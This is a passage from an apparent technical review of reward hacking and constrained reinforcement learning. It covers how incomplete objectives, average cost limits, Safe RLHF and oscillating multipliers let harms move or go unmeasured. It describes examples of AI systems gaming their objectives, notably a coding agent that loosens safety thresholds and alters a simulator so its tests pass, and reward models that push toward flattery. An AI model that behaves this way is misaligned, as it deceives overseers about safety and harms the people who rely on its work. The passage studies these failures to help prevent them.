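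The reply is strongest when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole, since learning systems tend to favor simple rules. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white, blue or red vases". But if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get them to press the button" may be simpler than the rule they intended.

Some evidence suggests that language models can generalize in this way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five tests, while one more test was hidden from them. The top method for each failure also improved on the original model's score on the hidden test. Methods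 tuned on only one test did not generalize. The hidden test measured the same kind of failure as the others, so the result supports the idea that a model can generalize from varied bans on one harm, but it doesn't show whether such bans prevent a different harm.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that designers can usually patch any failure they have identified, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so the software still passes its tests.

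They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D\bigl(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\bigr).$$

Here r* is the true reward, r̂ is the objective the agent pursues, and I is the information they share, in bits. V† is the lowest value that counts as safe, and v is roughly the value from optimizing an arbitrary objective. D measures how different two probabilities are. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent would bring it about, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The factor 1/p appears because the objective has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can probably reach at least one.

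With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real amount would be prohibitive, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how much information it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome. That amount reaches a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe. Their argument therefore depends on whether safe outcomes are that rare, which the theorem does not establish.

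The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, so the agent can't learn about other outcomes from a ban on one. In a second theorem, the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues expect this to help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a group as broad as "no vase breaks" is attainable in almost any environment, which makes 1/p close to 1.

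### Making harmless options the best ones left

Under the last premise, the optimizer finds a harmful neighbor, but it will move there only if that neighbor scores higher than every harmless option. Suppose a banned route earned the robot 10 points, three other harmful routes earn 9.5, 9 and 7, and the best harmless route earns 8. Once the designers also ban the routes worth 9.5 and 9, the robot takes the harmless one. They don't need to find the route worth 7. Penalties would work as well as bans if they lowered the scores of the 9.5 and 9 routes below 8.

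On this view, adding bans makes progress, as debugging does, because each ban leaves a loophole that is less rewarding or harder to exploit. Designers can also make harmful routes less attractive without listing them. If they cap the reward at 8 points, no harmful route earns more than the harmless one, and a small added disadvantage is enough to make the optimizer choose the harmless route. A time limit can rule out harmful plans that take longer than the task.

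These measures can make a system less useful. For example, an AI that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning. In Arbital's story, the AI's options also keep growing. A new ability could add a harmful route worth 12 points while the harmless one still earns 8, so bans that worked in every test may fail later. Arbital therefore recommends restricting an AI to kinds of action that people have approved, instead of allowing everything they haven't banned.

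Designers can also limit how hard the system searches. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that balances pursuing its objective against staying close to a default behavior, much as developers often keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. They prove that, however little information the designers can provide, some combination of objective and optimization strength does better than the default, as long as some of the default policies can turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find that combination.

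In a comment on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano agreed with most of the reasoning but did not expect the problem to matter much. He thought a design that maximizes a stated goal minus ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so reasonable people would mostly work on other designs. The entry's author replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options anyway. They disagreed mainly about what people will build. Constrained reinforcement learning, with a fixed reward and a short list of costs, is fairly close to the design Christiano dismissed.

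### An incomplete objective and a shared resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives exact conditions under which the unlisted harm has no limit. In its model, L numbers called *attributes* describe the state of the world, s, and people want more of each. Increasing any attribute raises both true utility, U(s), and the use of a shared resource, which is limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. Once the resource runs out, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute i also has a floor, b_i.

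The designers give the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. This outcome may not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable.

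The model needs a further condition to guarantee disaster. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee about every increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute. For every u and every omitted attribute k, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below if the floor b_k is low enough.

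To see why the condition is sufficient, take all the feasible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor allows it, the robot can still raise the proxy from that state by lowering attribute k. The highest possible proxy score is then greater than the score of any state in the set, so a robot that gets close enough to it must be in a state with utility below u.

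Suppose the only attributes are speed, s₁, and quiet, s₂, with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0 and U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂). The robot gets rewarded only for speed.

| Speed | Quiet | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

If quiet can't fall below −3, the loss stops at −20.1. If utility were s₁ + s₂, the robot could trade quiet for speed forever and utility would stay at 0. The compactness condition then fails, because the states with utility between u and 0 form an infinitely long strip.

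Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first and then falls. The final loss is moderate because the squares grow again when an attribute goes below zero, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would leave less room for revenue and engagement. The system ends with diversity and well-being at zero, revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each, and a utility of 14.1, when the best possible is 20. The loss can be unlimited only if making an omitted attribute worse keeps freeing up resources for the attributes in the proxy.

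The model also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resource. It doesn't naturally account for harms that fall together, such as collisions and damage, both of which the delivery robot avoided by driving slowly.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that the model considers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. They prove that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it responds to every attribute. In a simpler version of their model, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. Their theorems show that such a proxy can pass a test of its accuracy, but do not establish how likely training is to produce one.

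Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, both of which also assume that U is concave and C is convex. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot must avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. So they assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. The designers then include the J attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of resource:

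$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

Small improvements in this proxy are guaranteed to improve true utility. When speed is 1 and quiet is −1, speed has a sensitivity of 0.37 and quiet has a sensitivity of 2.72, so the designers should start rewarding quiet instead of speed. They can keep making such changes, provided the robot acts slowly enough and doesn't interfere with the updates. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

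Combining the two remedies is guaranteed to reach the best possible state, though neither remedy is on its own. At each update, the designers let the robot trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the rest constant. This requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

### How effort moves between tasks

Economists studied a similar problem in workers whose employers can measure only part of what they do. For example, suppose an agent divides 9 units of effort among three tasks, and effort e on a task produces quality 2√e. The agent maximizes the weighted sum of the three qualities. At the best division, the weight divided by √e is the same for every task, so effort is proportional to the square of the weight.

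With equal weights, each task gets 3 units, and total quality is 10.39. If the designers double the weight on one task, that task gets 6 units and the other two get 1.5 each. Total quality, counting all three equally, falls to 9.80.

Now suppose the agent can use as much effort as it likes, at a constant penalty of 0.577 per unit. With equal weights, it again spends 3 units on each task. Doubling one weight raises the effort on that task to 12 and leaves the other two at 3. The other tasks therefore lost effort in the earlier case because the budget was shared. When total effort is fixed, doubling the weight raises the marginal value of effort from 0.577 to 0.816, and the agent cuts back on the other tasks. If the penalty per unit instead rises in proportion to total effort, the other tasks still lose effort, but less than under a fixed budget.

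| Supply of effort | Favored task | Each other task | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3 | 3 | 10.39 |
| Fixed total | 6 | 1.5 | 9.80 |
| Price rises with the total | 7.56 | 1.89 | 11.00 |
| Constant price | 12 | 3 | 13.86 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general case. A worker chooses effort levels t₁ and t₂ at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂) and receives α₁ and α₂ per unit of measured performance. The worker increases each effort until its marginal cost equals its pay. When α₁ rises and α₂ stays the same, the two efforts change in the ratio

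$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

C₂₂ is positive and measures how quickly the marginal cost of the second task rises. The cross term C₁₂ measures how much work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and effort on the second task falls as effort on the first rises. If it is negative, they are complements, and both efforts rise. If it is zero, effort on the second task doesn't change.

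Their main illustration is paying teachers for their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not, they suppose, higher-order thinking. If B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of teaching the two, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})},$$

where r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ₁² is the noise in the test. Suppose there is no noise and both benefits are 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, half the value of the basic skills. If it is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5, because rewarding basic skills also improves the teaching of higher-order thinking. Designers who know that an unmeasured harm exists can therefore respond by weakening the reward for what they do measure.

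Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that the contractor minds how much effort the job takes but not how it is divided, and that the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all effort away from the unmeasured part, so the client should pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

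### Reward hacking with limited evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. They start from four axioms. Quality has N ≥ 2 dimensions, the evaluation covers only K < N of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its total effort is at most B. People give dimension i a weight w_i, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a weight r_i. The agent acts as if its weights were

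$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In their paper, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation, rather than people's actual goals, drives the agent's behavior. It is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. Effort has diminishing returns in every dimension.

Their Proposition 1 is that the agent puts too little effort into dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover, which leaves people worse off than under the best division of effort. The proof compares the ratio w̃_i/w_i across dimensions, which is lowest, at 1 − λ, for the uncovered ones. Marginal returns, multiplied by the agent's weights, must be equal across dimensions. So if an uncovered dimension got more effort than in the best division, every other dimension would too, and total effort would exceed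 the budget.

The result is guaranteed only when the best division of effort gives some to every dimension. Wang and Huang also state it for cases where some dimensions get none, but the loss can disappear in those cases. For example, suppose quality in each dimension is log(1 + e), where e is the effort spent on it, total effort is 1, the true weights are 10 and 1, and the evaluation covers only the first dimension. The best division and the agent's division both put all the effort into the first dimension, so there is no loss.

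Wang and Huang call the ratio D_i = w̃_i/w_i the *distortion index*. Developers could estimate it before deployment, because they can compute how a reward model, the network that scores an AI's answers, responds to each aspect of quality. For instance, if the reward model gives more weight to pleasing the user than people do, the index for user satisfaction is above 1, and Wang and Huang predict that the AI will flatter users.

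The index is useful for comparing dimensions, but a value above 1 does not guarantee too much effort, contrary to the paper's claim. Consider the three tasks with quality 2√e, a budget of 9, true weights of 1 and λ = 0.5. If the evaluation gives the first task a weight of 9 and the second 1.2, and ignores the third, the indices are 5, 1.1 and 0.5. Effort on the second task still falls from 3 to 0.41, because the first task takes almost the whole budget.

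A second proposition concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. It rests on two assumptions about growth. A fifth axiom holds that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that a fixed share α of all pairs of tools adds another, so that T tools give at least

$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

dimensions. The other assumption is that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T². Since each covered dimension costs at least a fixed amount, the covered share K/N then tends to zero.

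This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, but it may take many tools before the effect matters. If α is 0.1, N takes its minimum value and evaluators can cover five dimensions per tool, they can cover every dimension when there are 10 tools, 84% when there are 100 and about 10% when there are 1,000. Wang and Huang defend the slower growth in spending by noting that connecting a new tool takes a fixed amount of work, while testing it with all the existing tools takes more work as their number grows.

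They also consider the objection that one evaluator could judge the agent's whole performance, and answer that a single score covers only one dimension. But a single score can depend on every dimension. In their own model, people's overall objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all N qualities, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would divide its effort in the best way. The result depends on which qualities affect the score, and how accurately, rather than on how many numbers the evaluator reports.

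Wang and Huang acknowledge that qualities can also improve together. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, rewarding accuracy also improves coherence. They still expect some neglect of any uncovered quality that is not perfectly correlated with the covered ones.

### Leaving out a harm and tightening another limit

Most of these theorems compare an incomplete objective with a complete one, or the world after optimization with the world before. Testing for displacement requires comparing a looser limit on a listed harm with a tighter one, while another harm stays unlisted in both cases. Whether the tighter limit increases the unlisted harm depends on the model.

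In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, tightening a constraint may not make the omitted harm any worse. Suppose the designers reward s₁, require s₂ to be at least d, and omit s₃, which cannot fall below −3. The three must satisfy s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 0. To maximize s₁, the robot sets s₂ to d and s₃ to −3, which leaves s₁ at 3 − d. Raising d from 0 to 1 lowers the reward from 3 to 2, but s₃ stays at −3. A tighter constraint could lower s₃ only if s₃ were still above its minimum, for example because training had stopped early.

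The effort example gives a different answer. Suppose the three tasks are now three ways of earning reward, each yielding 2√e for e units of effort. Each unit of effort does one unit of listed harm on the first task, one unit of unlisted harm on the second, and no harm on the third. With 9 units of effort, the agent spends 3 on each. If the designers limit the first to 1 unit, the agent spends 4 on each of the others. The listed harm falls by 2 and the unlisted harm rises by 1, so the displacement ratio is 0.5. If total effort is not fixed and each unit instead subtracts a constant amount from the agent's reward, effort on the second task stays at 3 and the ratio is 0.

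Holmstrom and Milgrom come closest to the question when they ask which private activities, such as personal phone calls, an employer should forbid during working hours. The worker divides time between the employer's task, which pays a constant α per hour, and private activities with diminishing returns. As long as the worker does some paid work, they spend time on each permitted activity until its marginal benefit falls to α. Because α is constant, that point does not depend on which other activities the employer permits. So if the employer bans phone calls, all the freed time goes to the paid task and no other private activity increases. If the private activities are harmful, banning one does not increase the harm from the others, but it does increase any harm that the paid task causes.

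Adding an item to an evaluation can also cause displacement. Suppose Wang and Huang's model has three dimensions, each with quality 2√e for effort e, a total effort budget of 9, λ = 0.5, and all true and evaluation weights equal to 1. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, the efforts are 6, 1.5 and 1.5, and total quality is 9.80. If it also covers the second, the efforts become 4, 4 and 1. Quality falls in the third dimension, but total quality rises to 10.00.

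## Harm that moves inside a constraint that is met

In the examples so far, tightening a limit on one harm could increase a different one, such as broken fences instead of collisions. The pattern of the harm being limited can also change while the constraint is still met, because the standard constraint limits an average, and very different patterns of harm can have the same average.

### The same average with a different spread

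Suppose a constraint allows a robot to cause an average of 1 unit of harm per episode (one full run of the task). A robot that causes 1 unit in every episode meets this budget, and so does one that causes 100 units in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest. If 1 unit is a scratched bumper and 100 units is a serious injury, the difference matters a great deal to people. But both robots satisfy the constraint equally, and the Lagrange multiplier doesn't distinguish between them because it responds only to the gap between the average and the budget.

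Tightening the budget can therefore make the worst episodes worse. Here is a case with invented figures:

| Policy | Reward | Cost in 99 episodes of 100 | Cost in the other one | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gambling | 9 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Careful | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of 2, the robot follows the steady policy. If the designers cut the budget to 1, it switches to the gambling policy, which earns 1 point more than the careful one. The average cost halves, but the cost of the worst tenth rises from 2 to 10. If we count the worst-tenth cost as the unlisted harm, the displacement ratio is 8.

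Sometimes the agent gains nothing from an uneven pattern of damage, but the constraint still allows it. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can keep going left, which earns 1 point and does 1 unit of damage each time, or go right and stop. Under a limit of 5 on average damage, one of the best policies is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. The agent then does no damage in a sixth of episodes, more than 5 units in a third of them, and 20 or more in about 2.6%. Going left five times earns the same reward on average and always does exactly 5 units of damage, but the agent has to keep count.

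### Limits on more than the average

Researchers have proposed several stricter kinds of limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formally defines most of them. In the table, C is the total cost of one episode.

| Constraint | Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average of C is at most d | Any spread of costs with that average |
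| Chance | C exceeds d with probability at most δ | Any severity in the episodes that exceed d |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The worst fraction α of episodes has an average C of at most d | Rarer and costlier episodes within that fraction |
| Almost-sure | C is at most d with probability 1 | Any timing of the harm within the episode |
| State-wise | The cost stays within its limit at every step | Small harms that add up over many steps |

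The gambling policy meets a chance constraint that lets 1% of episodes exceed the limit, and it would still meet it if the bad episode had a cost of a million units. A CVaR limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes would allow one episode in a hundred to have a cost of 250, if the others had none.

A chance constraint often limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. As Wachi and colleagues explain, that probability can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so designers can enforce the constraint by limiting the expected number instead. But this can be far too strict. A robot that spends 100 steps in unsafe states in only one episode out of 100 meets a 1% chance constraint exactly. Yet its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 1, which is 100 times the limit of 0.01 this approach would impose.

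Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended a training method to handle chance constraints directly. They used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and the controllers worked on the real machines without further training. Their guarantee allows for small violations because training has to estimate the probability of failure from a limited number of episodes. It also rests on assumptions that the robot experiments did not meet.

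### Stricter limits in simulation

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for training agents to meet the almost-sure constraint. The method gives the agent the remaining fraction of its budget as an extra input, so it can track how much it has used, as the left-or-right example required. Once the agent exceeds the budget, a penalty replaces its reward. Costs can't be negative in this setting, so an agent that is within budget at the last step has been within budget throughout.

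One of their tests was Car Goal, in which a simulated car has to reach a goal near an unsafe area and incurs a cost for each step it spends inside. They compared Sauté with a Lagrangian method that limits the average and a CVaR method that limits the worst 1% of episodes. These are the costs they recorded during training:

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
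| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| CVaR | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Task scores were similar, between 2.72 and 2.96. The experimenters had set the budget at about the unconstrained agent's average cost, so the limit on the average hardly restricted the Lagrangian method, and its worst episodes were almost as bad as without the limit. The comparison shows how much harm an average limit can permit, but not how tightening it affects the worst episodes. Sauté did not fully achieve its aim either. Its mean cost was 0.22 and at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, so the rest must have averaged about 22 or more, which is over the budget.

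The unsafe area in Car Goal was always in the same place. Later results on harder navigation tasks, with hazards in new places each time, are much less encouraging. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on three such tasks, with a limit of 25 on average cost. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. These averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

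Most of these policies also missed the average limit, so they don't show harm moving inside a limit that is met. One algorithm, constrained policy optimization, did meet the limit on the simplest task, with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth had a cost of 139. It also earned only 2.9 points, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

Tetteh and Fleming also tried stricter methods on these navigation tasks, including CVaR penalties and a budget input like Sauté's. As they increased the pressure to avoid costs, reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Displacement into rare episodes would produce such a rise, but they trained each configuration only once.

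In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, tightening the average limit had the opposite effect. On the HalfCheetah task, one Lagrangian algorithm with a budget of 25 had an average cost of 308, and the worst tenth of its episodes had a cost of 597. In a single run with a training budget of 10, the worst tenth had a cost of zero. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes are controllable when an agent can often be safe and earn a high reward in the same episode. Their evidence can't show whether this or some other difference between running and navigation explains the result.

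One of their comparisons also shows why a chance constraint can be misleading. With one hazard on the map, a policy stayed within budget in 90% of episodes, and the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was 40.9. With two hazards, another policy stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, but the cost in its worst tenth was 116.2. The second policy looks better if judged by the share of episodes within budget.

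### Some places and people bear more of the harm

A limit may also apply to an average over starting positions, neighborhoods or users. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a version of the task where good performance tends to incur safety costs. Two algorithms that limited average cost learned to favor performance from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost was within the limit, but the cost depended heavily on where the pendulum started.

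A single multiplier applies the same penalty to each unit of harm wherever it occurs, so the agent keeps causing harm wherever the extra reward exceeds that penalty. Suppose that driving fast causes one collision per shift in the town center and one in the suburbs, and gains the robot 8 extra points in the center but only 2 in the suburbs. If the designers cut the budget from 2 collisions to 1, the robot slows down in the suburbs and keeps driving fast in the center. People in the center now bear all the collisions instead of half, but they are no worse off, because a higher penalty never increases collisions in one area if the two areas don't affect each other. If the robot also moved deliveries from the suburbs to the center, collisions there could rise.

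In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that using a single Lagrange multiplier, or penalty weight, for all states tends to make an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They train a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. This helps only if the state includes the information relevant to safety. For example, a robot can't learn to be more careful around wheelchair users if it can't distinguish them from other pedestrians.

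### Different harms in one number

Designers often add several kinds of harm into a single cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, for example, the cost at each step is the number of different violations at that step. Suppose a robot's cost is the number of scrapes plus injuries it causes. One policy causes four scrapes and earns 10 points, another causes two injuries and earns 9, and no other policy does as well within the limits. Cutting the cost budget from 4 to 2 makes the robot switch from causing four scrapes to causing two injuries.

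Requiring the limit to hold almost surely would not help, because both policies cause the same total in every episode. The designers have to give injuries a larger weight or a separate budget.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Language models are more exposed to this kind of offsetting because their harmfulness scores can be negative. A common approach, Safe RLHF, trains a model to be helpful while keeping the average score from a harmfulness model below a limit. An answer that scores above zero counts as unsafe, and a very safe answer may score well below zero.

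Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the result "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. With robots whose costs are never negative, an average limit of zero would rule out all harm. (Costs can also cancel over the course of training, when a model alternates between breaking a limit and staying well below it.)

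Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The two answers then have an average cost of 2.5, which the model can reduce only by making the unsafe answer safer. Training scores every answer on helpfulness and penalizes only the unsafe ones. The penalty weight grows, up to a cap, as long as the model keeps giving unsafe answers.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models, using the same harmfulness model for training and scoring:

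| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below the limit of zero, yet almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO lowered Llama's average cost a great deal further, so it may have helped partly by pushing harder for safety overall. The Alpaca results are better evidence that rectification itself matters, because the two methods reached similar average costs, but 9.4% of answers were unsafe after Safe RLHF and 3.9% after RePO. GPT-4, judging answers to a mostly different set of prompts, rated 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's answers safe, against 51%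 for Safe RLHF.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing safety on every answer makes training brittle, because it means optimizing against the worst possible answer. Its own method averages the costs of answers first and then replaces a negative average with zero, so two answers with costs of −10 and 5 incur no penalty. The criticism applies less to RePO as Peng and colleagues ran it, because they set each sampled answer's negative cost to zero and averaged the results instead of searching for the worst answer. For the same reason, RePO does not guarantee that every answer is safe.

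Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They rank a model's answers by cost, do the same for the original model, and compare the two lists rank by rank. The improvements must add up to a set amount, so a large improvement among safe answers can meet the requirement while the worst answers get worse. To prevent that, designers can give more weight to the highest-cost ranks.

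With all the weight on the costliest ranks, as in CVaR, 97% of answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The worst answers improved, but the average cost was higher, so limiting the worst answers can raise costs elsewhere in the distribution. The trade was probably a good one here, because most of the increase must have been among answers that were already very safe.

### Missing harms and underestimated harms

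All these limits assume that the recorded costs are accurate. Some agents plan with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of their actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such an agent can overlook a harm. The harm may be missing from the costs in the agent's objective, or it may be underestimated, meaning that a cost covers it but the model predicts too little of it. Better predictions can fix an underestimated harm, but they can't make an agent avoid a harm that its objective ignores.

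Tightening the limit may not help with an underestimated harm either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a harm limit of zero and two actions. The safe action earns nothing and does no harm. The unsafe one earns 1 point and does 1 unit of harm, but the model has never encountered this harm and predicts zero for both actions, so the agent chooses the unsafe one. Each real violation raises the penalty multiplier, but the predicted harm it multiplies is zero, so the agent never changes its choice.

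If the model underestimates the harm of some actions more than others, a tighter limit can increase the harm it is meant to reduce. Suppose one route earns 10 points and causes 1 unit of harm, which the model predicts correctly. Another earns 9 points and causes 1.5 units, but the model predicts 0.5. If designers cut the limit on predicted harm from 1 to 0.5, the agent switches to the second route, and actual harm rises by half. Comparing predicted harm with measured harm would expose this error, but not a type of harm that both measures leave out.

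## Multipliers that overshoot, oscillate and compete

The comparisons so far assumed that training finds the best policy for each budget. In practice, training adjusts the policy and the multiplier together, and the multiplier usually starts at the wrong value. The recorded cost can then swing above and below the budget for a long time, and unlisted harms swing with it. These swings can look like displacement even when the best policies at the two budgets show none.

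### Why a learned multiplier oscillates

Suppose a robot's policy is a single number x, its speed. It earns x points and causes x collisions, which must not exceed d, so the Lagrangian is x − λ(x − d). Training raises or lowers x to increase this expression, and changes λ in proportion to the violation:

$$x' = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \lambda' = x - d,$$

where the prime means the rate of change as training goes on. The solution is x = d and λ = 1, and a robot that starts there stays there.

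From any other starting point, the robot never settles at (d, 1). While it drives too fast, λ rises. When x has come back down to d, λ is at its highest, so the robot keeps slowing down. λ then falls, but x doesn't start to rise again until λ has dropped below 1, and by then the robot is at its slowest. The pair (x, λ) travels in a circle around (d, 1), because its squared distance from the center, (x − d)² + (λ − 1)², changes at a rate of 2(x − d)(1 − λ) + 2(λ − 1)(x − d), which is always zero.

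Real training moves in separate steps, which can make the oscillations grow. If each step changes both x and λ by η times their rates, computed from the old values, the squared distance from the center of the circle is multiplied by 1 + η² each time. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 steps, or a little over two trips around the circle. The multiplier λ can't go below zero, which stops the growth once the swings in x are somewhat larger than 1. If training updates x first and then uses the new x to update λ, the path stays close to a circle.

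### What the swings do to an unlisted harm

Tightening a limit can start an oscillation. Suppose the robot has settled at d = 1.5, with λ = 1, and the designers cut d to 1 all at once. The robot is now 0.5 over the limit and starts oscillating. Suppose also that property damage, which is unconstrained, grows with the square of speed.

| Point in the cycle | Speed and collisions | Multiplier | Damage |
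|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| One quarter | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Collisions average exactly 1 over the cycle, which meets the limit. Damage averages 1.125, although a steady speed of 1 would cause only 1. Damage grows with the square of speed, so the fast half of the cycle adds more damage than the slow half removes. In general, a swing of size a adds a²/2. The swings wouldn't change the average of a harm proportional to speed, and they would slightly lower the average of a harm that levels off at higher speeds.

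Damage still halves in this example, from 2.25 to 1.125. But the swings can produce a harm that neither steady policy causes. Suppose the robot blocks the pavement whenever its speed is below 0.75. It blocks nobody at a steady speed of 1.5 or 1, but when its speed swings, it blocks the pavement for a third of every cycle. Someone who counted blockages during training would report displacement, even though the ratio for the two best policies is zero.

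### Damping the swings

The swings die out if the penalty depends on the current violation as well as on past ones. Let the penalty be λ + K(x − d), where K is a constant called the *gain*. The deviation u = x − d then obeys

$$u'' + K u' + u = 0,$$

the equation of a spring with friction. With K = 1, the swings shrink by 97% each cycle. At K = 2 the robot returns to the limit without oscillating, and with a much larger K it creeps back slowly.

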